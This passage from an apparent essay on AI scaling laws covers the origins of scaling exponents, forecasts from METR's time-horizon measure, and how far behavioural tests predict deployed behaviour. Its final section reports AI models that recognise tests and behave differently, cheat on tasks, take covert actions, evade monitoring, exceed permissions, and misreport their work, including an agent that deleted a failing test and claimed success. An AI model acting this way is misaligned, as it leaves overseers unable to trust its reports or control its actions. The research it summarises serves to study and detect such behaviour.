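The prediction held on artificial data that Michaud's team built from separate skills. They also used a program to sort a language model's successes into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies fell at about the rate the scaling law requires. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the team's model predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the one for the number of training steps.

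These two explanations may be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents one mathematical model of data that produces separate skills under some conditions. Under other conditions, the loss depends on how finely the network can approximate the data, as in Sharma and Kaplan's argument.

### Crowded directions and distant words

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes the loss to overlap between the network's representations of tokens. A language model represents each token as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the network's width. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another, but a model with a width of a few thousand may have 50,000 tokens to represent. The directions therefore overlap, and when one token is active, the network partly responds as if others were too.

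Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. For ν directions of length 1, the largest squared overlap is at least:

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

With 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions this is about 0.00098, and in 2,000 dimensions about 0.00048. When there are many more directions than dimensions, it is nearly 1/m. The loss from overlaps should therefore halve when the width doubles, giving an exponent of 1 for width. The result depends little on how often each token occurs, unless a few tokens are far more common than the rest.

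Liu's team first tested this on a small artificial network. By changing a training setting, they could make it represent all features with overlaps or only the most common ones without overlaps. The exponent was close to 1 for many patterns of feature frequency when the representations overlapped, but depended on the frequencies when they didn't, much as in Michaud's account. The team then found that in four families of language models, the squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m and the exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from Hoffmann's networks.

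An exponent near 1 would not establish this explanation by itself, because other theories also predict that loss is inversely proportional to width. The measured overlaps are better evidence because they bear directly on the proposed mechanism. But Liu and colleagues cannot predict the exponent α in Hoffmann's formula, because they have no theory of how depth, the number of steps in a network's calculation, affects loss. That exponent describes how loss falls as the total number of weights grows, so it depends on how engineers increase a network's depth as they make it wider.

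The exponent for data, β, is the subject of Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They begin with the fact that words tell us more about nearby words than about distant ones:

1. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as 1/n^c.
2. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces false correlations of about 1/√D. A network can learn from a real correlation only if it is stronger than this.
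3. The greatest distance over which the network can learn therefore grows as D^(1/(2c)).
4. Someone who has read the previous n tokens is still uncertain about the next one. This uncertainty falls towards its minimum as 1/n^g.
5. If the network makes good use of all the tokens within reach, its extra loss falls as 1/D^(g/(2c)).

The predicted exponent is g/(2c). For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta's team measured g as 0.325 and c as 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141 ± 0.025. The team then trained networks from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. The observed exponents agreed with the predictions, within the margins of error, over most of the range for the stories and the whole range for Wikipedia.

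This is the most direct success so far in predicting an exponent for real text. As with Einstein's 43 arc-seconds, nobody adjusted a number in the formula to get the right answer. The prediction still depends partly on training, though. Texts are too varied for anyone to calculate g by counting, so Cagnetta's team estimated it from the losses of trained networks, although several different kinds of network gave similar values. Their experiments also covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

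Liu's and Cagnetta's explanations could both be right, because one concerns a network's width and the other its data. Hume's principle of elasticity turned out to cover different mechanisms in steel and rubber, and the scaling law may also have several. Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a power law in the loss has to come from one in the data, as it does in Michaud's and Cagnetta's explanations. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks on sequences made by moving at random between linked points. Cagnetta and colleagues report that the loss still followed a power law, although the data had no obvious power law.

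### The programme called learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that unexplained laws are normal in a young science, since scientists found many laws of physics before they could explain them. No framework can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the network's design, and Simon's team regard that prediction as the decisive test of any theory. They call their hoped-for theory "learning mechanics" because it would start from the rule by which training changes the weights, much as mechanics starts from the forces on a body.

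They can point to a regularity that researchers have already partly explained. Imagine the loss as a valley and the network as a ball that moves down it in steps. The steepness of the valley's curve, s, tends to rise during training until it is close to 2/η, where η is the number that sets the size of a step. It then stays near that value. To see why 2/η is special, suppose the loss is ½sx², where x is the distance from the bottom. The slope is sx, so one step of gradient descent changes x to:

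x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If s is greater than 2/η, then 1 − ηs is less than −1, and each step carries the ball past the bottom and leaves it farther away than it was. With η = 0.01, this happens when s exceeds 200. In a real network the valley is not exactly this shape. Theorists have shown how the swings can push the weights towards flatter ground, which brings s back down, but they still can't fully explain why s rises.

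Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme, including that researchers would have found a theory during the past few decades if one were possible. They reply that networks worth explaining are recent, that experiments are now quick, and that other sciences took decades too. This is a good answer to the claim that no theory is possible, but it gives no estimate of when one will arrive.

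Others say existing theories cover only very simple networks and will never explain large language models. Simon's team accept that the work will take a long time, but say theories of single parts are already useful. For example, engineers can use theory to work out how to change the step size when they make a network larger, even though it doesn't explain everything the network does. Physicists also used the gas law long before they could explain why gases condense, though the success of partial theories does not guarantee a complete one.

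A further objection is that people care about what a network does, and a theory of weights and averages is too detailed or too abstract to address this. Simon's team compare their programme to physics and say others will need to study networks in ways that resemble biology and psychology. They thereby concede part of the objection, since someone could explain every exponent and still not know which abilities a network has at a given loss.

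Some critics want a theory of data instead, since most explanations of scaling laws appeal to the data. Simon's team think both are necessary. Cagnetta's argument supports this view because it depends on a network quickly learning to use the tokens within its reach. Cagnetta's team expect shallow networks to fail at this, so the statistics of the text alone cannot determine the exponent.

The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon's team think it more likely that human scientists will make the main advances with the help of AI, though that forecast may prove wrong. They also say that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems, which would be true whoever found the theory. A theory discovered by a machine would also show that the explanation could be known.

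### Hume's limit or an early stage

The lack of an explanation for scaling laws looks much more like a sign of an early science than an example of Hume's permanent limit. Hume's claim was about the most general laws, which can't be derived from anything further. But a scaling law describes the result of applying a procedure that people wrote to text that they collected, so it must follow from the procedure, the text, and the random choices made along the way.

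Researchers may still never find a short explanation. The exponents may depend on so many details of the text, the network and the training that the only way to learn them is to train the network and measure them. Simon and colleagues take the simplicity of the laws as a strong sign that a simple explanation exists. This hope is reasonable, since the regular behaviour of gases had a simple explanation, but simple curves can also arise when several causes happen to combine smoothly. In that case the obstacle would be complexity, which might be greater for some networks than for others, whereas Hume's limit would apply equally to all of them.

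To test these theories, researchers can build artificial languages with chosen values of c and g and check whether the exponent changes as Cagnetta's formula predicts. They can also measure intrinsic dimension, overlaps and text statistics for the same network, and publish each theory's prediction before training a larger network.

If Cagnetta's theory passes such tests, it will explain the exponent for data by how quickly correlations fade in human writing. That would still leave the question of why they fade at that rate. Cagnetta's team suggest the answer may lie in the way language builds sentences out of phrases and phrases out of words, but one could then ask why people build sentences that way. An engineer who wants to know how much a network will gain from ten times more text can leave those questions open. She needs to know the exponent and whether the next batch of text is similar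 enough to the last for the exponent to stay the same.

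## Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do

Even with an exact forecast of a network's loss, a forecaster can't tell whether the network will be able to add long numbers or find a bug in a program. Predicting that requires either a rule that connects loss to success on particular tasks or a separate law for the abilities.

### Sudden abilities

Some abilities appear abruptly as networks grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks that need several steps of reasoning, for example, small language models did no better than random guessing, while models above a certain size did much better. Anyone who extrapolated from the small models' scores would have missed this improvement.

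Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If a network gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, its scores are:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Loss per digit | Chance of getting all ten right |
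|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The network improves steadily at single digits, but its test score stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer's team used scores that give partial credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds that the team accepted some jumps might be real.

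Someone who knows how the score depends on the accuracy per digit can predict a jump of this kind by extrapolating that accuracy and raising it to the tenth power. For most useful tasks, such as repairing a program, nobody knows the corresponding rule. The jump also matters in practice, since an answer with nine of its ten digits correct is still wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that whether a jump is an illusion depends partly on what counts as mastering the task.

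Some jumps in ability remain even when models are given partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. They scored each model by its accuracy, the probability it gave to the correct answer, and the squared error of its probabilities. All three scores began to improve only when the model's loss fell below a certain level. Knowing that level would help forecasters, but they can find it only after some model has passed it.

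Chance may also determine which networks acquire an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks that learned addition and were then tested on longer sums than those in their training. Networks that differed only in the random choices made during training fell into two groups, one much better than the other, even when scored on a continuous scale. For a single network of this kind, the best possible forecast may be the probability that it acquires the ability.

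In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing data to check how often a simple rule connects loss to success on tasks. A straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. An engineer can therefore trust a forecast of loss much more than a forecast of abilities she derives from it.

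### Measuring ability in human time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, looks for a law of abilities without going through loss. Its measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR finds it in four steps:

1. It assembles tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Since January 2026 there have been 228.
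2. It pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid times and uses an expert's estimate.
3. It runs an AI agent, which is a language model with software that lets it use a computer, several times on each task.
4. It fits a curve to the agent's results.

The curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person a time t, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h/4^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its β was about 1.

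The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do, though people often take it for the time the system can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

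The horizons of the leading models have grown roughly exponentially with their release dates. If the horizon is T₀ on some day and doubles every D days, then d days later it is:

T = T₀ × 2^(d/D)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives different values of D for different starting years. The table's last column applies each value to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes when Anthropic released it in November 2025.

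| Models released since | Doubling time in days | Horizon forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 93 hours |

The longer record contains more models, but it is the wrong one to use if the causes of progress changed in 2024. Forecasters cannot tell from the formula whether those causes changed, because it does not include them.

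The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, which would give a forecast of 49 hours instead of 93. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, so the trend from older to recent models became steeper.

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not make it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty for 26 AI systems and compared it with the human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold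 increases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes, so part of the fast growth since then may come from the range where difficulty hardly rises. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

### How exact are the horizons?

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves. The penalty made every curve a little too flat and exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

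METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that other reasonable choices matter more. Fitting a different curve can lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes when the public tasks were excluded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap comes from a few tasks of a kind that suits the model. The times that tasks take humans are also uncertain, since about one in five expert estimates is off by more than a factor of four.

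Opus 4.6 offered a first test of the two trends, but METR's measurement was too imprecise to tell them apart. When the model came out, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of about 7 hours and the trend since 2024 implied about 9. METR estimated 12 hours, which is closer to the faster trend, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes both predictions.

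The difficulty grew with the next models. METR needs tasks that an agent mostly fails in order to find where the agent's success rate falls to one half, and it had few such tasks left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. All three forecasts in the table are above that limit.

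METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new results, published on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

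### A constant chance of failure

Someone who knew why agents fail at longer tasks would have a better idea of which curve to fit. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a very simple reason. A long task consists of many steps, an agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them, and it rarely recovers from a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its success then falls with the length of a task as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

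p = (1/2)^(t/h)

This would explain why an agent with an 8-hour horizon cannot simply do a 16-hour task as two 8-hour ones. It has a 50% chance of completing each half, and so only a 25% chance of completing both.

The hypothesis also predicts, without any adjustable parameters, that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which Ord thought close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the predicted three times. Opus 4.5 was much further off. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

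That failure is less decisive than it looks because the 27-minute figure comes from METR's curve, which allows almost no failures on very short tasks. An agent that fails a few of them gets a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon. METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about a tenth to more than a fifth, though the agent's results on longer tasks hadn't changed.

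*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative that does not divide tasks into steps. It treats an attempt as a match between the agent and the task, and rates the task by how long it takes a human. In the simplest version, the agent's chance of success is h/(h + t), where t is the human time and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is METR's curve with β equal to 1. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then exactly 0.25, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but this account also fits Opus 4.5 badly.

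Another possibility is that the chance of failure changes during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out:

p = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

An agent's chance of failing per minute is constant if κ is 1, and falls the longer it works without failing if κ is less than 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

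Under Hamilton's curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.322^(1/κ), or about 0.15 if κ is 0.6. A ratio of 0.09 requires a κ of about 0.48, but the κ fitted to Opus 4.5 was similar to those of other models, which Ord found puzzling. The mismatch may be partly because the 0.09 and the fitted κ come from different curves.

Ord may have given up too easily on the idea that the chance of failure is constant during a task. As he foresaw in a footnote to his first paper, if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the chance of failure can appear to fall during a task even when it is constant within each one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 8 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks. Extrapolating from that figure with a single constant rate would predict 1% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent actually succeeds on 25% of them, because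 it still has an even chance on the easier kind.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general and proposes running the agent twice on each task to get around it. If the chance of failure is constant within each task, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as likely as passing a two-hour task of the same kind once. In the example, both happen 45% of the time. If failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, passing the one-hour task twice will be more likely than passing the two-hour task once.

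Zhao applied the test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling chance of failure for any model, but did find evidence of a rising chance for five of the strongest models in the older data. This result is uncertain because the test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that difficulty is distributed in the same way at every task length. The result also disappeared in the newer data when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. Even if the chance of failure does rise, the reason might only be that difficulty for an AI system grows faster than human time. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

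The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon, where there are plenty of results, but it matters a great deal at the high success rates that reliable agents need. Ord calculates that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the value METR's curve gives, though the two fit the data about equally well.

### Trends against theories

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2021 whether trends are a good guide to the future of AI. Christiano expects fairly continuous progress. He argues that before anyone builds a system that can do something remarkable, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, because many people are competing to make each improvement. If he is right, a forecaster can extend measured trends without a theory of intelligence.

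Yudkowsky attacked a popular way of using trends in an essay of the same year, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Forecasters estimate how much computing the human brain does, or how much it would take to produce something like it, and then work out when computers will be able to supply that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 and expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2010. They reached the speed he had named, but nobody had built a machine that could think like a person. Yudkowsky objected that brains and AI systems use computing differently, so we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. New methods can also change how much is necessary, and we can't tell from the trend in computing power when people will find them.

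The objection is strong against Moravec's method, which extrapolates an input and then guesses how much of it is enough. It is weaker against time horizons, because METR measures what systems can do and needs no assumption about brains. But it also applies when people draw broader conclusions from a time horizon. The trend doesn't show whether a system that can do METR's month-long programming tasks could also run a research project.

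The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines both approaches. It starts from METR's trend but allows each doubling to take less time than the last. One reason is that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, which multiply the horizon by 1,024, then take 26 months instead of 40. The formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months, so a small assumption about the doublings can largely determine the forecast.

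METR's data do not show whether the doubling time is getting shorter. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend shapes to the data, and all four fitted equally well. The 95% interval for when horizons reach 125 years of human work is June 2031 to October 2033 if the trend is a straight line, and July 2028 to March 2032 if it bends upwards. Any reason to expect one shape over another therefore has to come from outside the data, from some view of what causes progress.

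### If AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI systems. This could change the causes behind the trend, much as Lucas warned that a new policy can change the behaviour behind an economic regularity. If research went twice as fast from now on, a doubling time of 88.6 days would become about 44.

Faster programming doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. Suppose they spend half their time thinking and programming and half waiting. If AI makes the first half four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast, and no improvement to the first half alone could more than double the project's speed. The measured trend in AI progress already includes any help that AI has given, so a forecaster who adds that help separately counts it twice.

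The evidence so far is mixed. According to a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, mentioned by Newsroom America, AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But METR's new tasks also asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

METR tried a different measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 of work on each 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5's apparent gains were random noise. The contest was hard because people had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

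The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks give a misleading picture of research. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI could complete only much shorter tasks than METR's figures suggest. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Naam's comparison also has a weakness, because employees may give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. But AI's ability to speed up AI research depends on its success at real research.

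Changes in the causes could also slow the trend. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster trend to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model's successful attempts. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The post forecasts that horizons will grow more slowly once it is a large part, in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which may be why models have improved faster at coding than at choosing what to study.

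### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast how AI would do on a set of difficult mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected the best system to answer 12.7% of the problems correctly, but it answered 50.3%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tested their disagreement by forecasting whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it a probability of about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached that standard. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both had thought success unlikely, and one result is only slight evidence about which of them reasons better.

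METR's own trend was also too slow. Its headline doubling time in March 2025 was seven months, which implies that horizons would grow about 2.4-fold in nine months, but METR (2026) reports that they grew about sixfold. The original report also suggested tentatively, from only six models, that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months. That estimate was more accurate, since it implies growth of 3.5-fold to eightfold over the same nine months.

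Even people close to the measurements were surprised. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by someone who works at METR, revisits the writer's forecasts for 2026. When the writer made them, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, about 5 hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month after making them, the writer thought the forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

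Forecasts about real work have instead overestimated progress, at least on Naam's figures. Between June and October 2026, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend had implied.

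## What tests of behaviour can show about future behaviour

Companies decide whether to release an AI system partly by observing how it behaves in tests. The tests can mislead them if the system behaves differently in use. For example, Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On ordinary roads, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed. In the laboratory, they could perform exactly like an honest manufacturer's cars, just as two of Hume's loaves could look the same but have different hidden powers. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring exhaust gases on the road.

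Two AI agents could differ in the same way. Suppose both obey every restriction during testing, but one obeys them everywhere and the other only where its surroundings look like a test. More tests in such surroundings will never distinguish the two agents.

### What 3,000 successes support

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find a 95% upper bound on p by setting this chance to 5%:

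(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is very nearly:

p = 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% also depends on how likely a low rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test alone can't show that. The testers would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

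The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers ran 30 situations 100 times each, and the system always does the same thing in the same situation, they have run only 30 independent trials, and the bound is nearly 10%. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles.

The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind the trials left out, and the system fails in half of them. It will fail about 5,000 times in a million uses, and the testers could run a billion more trials like the earlier ones without seeing any of these failures.

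### Making tests more like use

Testers cannot put a model in every situation it might meet, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges, so they have to choose a sample. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes taking the sample from real use. Testers remove identifying details from recent conversations with an existing model and have the new model continue the conversations. The conversations need to be recent because people's uses of AI change, and OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures as current ones.

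The method is harder to apply to agents. If an agent runs a different command from the one in the original session, the testers have no record of the output it would have produced. OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate that output, and any inconsistency in it can reveal that the situation is artificial.

Researchers can also count failures in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them, and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent that was asked to update a program's tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests had been converted. At these rates, a representative sample of 3,000 sessions would contain about 60 cases of each, but to find them testers would need to check what the agent did instead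 of relying on its summary.

### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the emissions test, but AI models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench (2026)* describes an earlier study in which nine leading models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

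A model that recognises a test might behave as usual, or it might change its behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported training two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests across more than 180 artificial situations, the training cut one model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, which could account for part of the improvement.

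The researchers therefore changed how aware the models were of being tested. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that harmful covert behaviour became more common when they removed this awareness and less common when they introduced it. He also reports that awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

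IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Reading a model's reasoning therefore gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* reports that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it studied.

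Later system cards mostly report more signs of test awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, the readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a definite choice it made, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the choices changed. Without that information, nobody can say whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

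### Tests that make a model look worse

Claude Fable 5.2 apparently behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, whereas its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, although it had almost never cheated on most of the benchmark's deliberate traps. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

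*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. The test measured whether agents respect warnings. All six did worse in the test than in the real situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on the study.

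The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In the second case, it may have treated the warning as one of those instructions.

This pattern alone could mislead, as the survey of walkers did in Southam, because situations that invite a wrong guess may also be harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the model. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose greatly raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one greatly lowered it. This is good evidence that a model's idea of the purpose affects its behaviour. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers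 could only roughly match test situations to real ones.

Other results are mixed too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a model behaves as its makers intend (its alignment) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

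Testers therefore cannot correct for a model recognising a test by always lowering its score. But a test that gives the wrong failure rate may still rank models usefully. In OpenAI's study, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Testers need a representative sample to estimate how often a system fails, but a single failure in any realistic situation shows that it can fail. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testers saw the model tend to exceed its permissions without checking first. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI shelved the release, and later cited the model in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as one it had held back to meet its safety standards.

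OpenAI did not need to know the cause to make this decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the root cause afterwards, use the same base model for later systems, and reward the correct behaviour in training. If a later system then passes the old tests, it may have improved generally or only in situations like the tests. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports.

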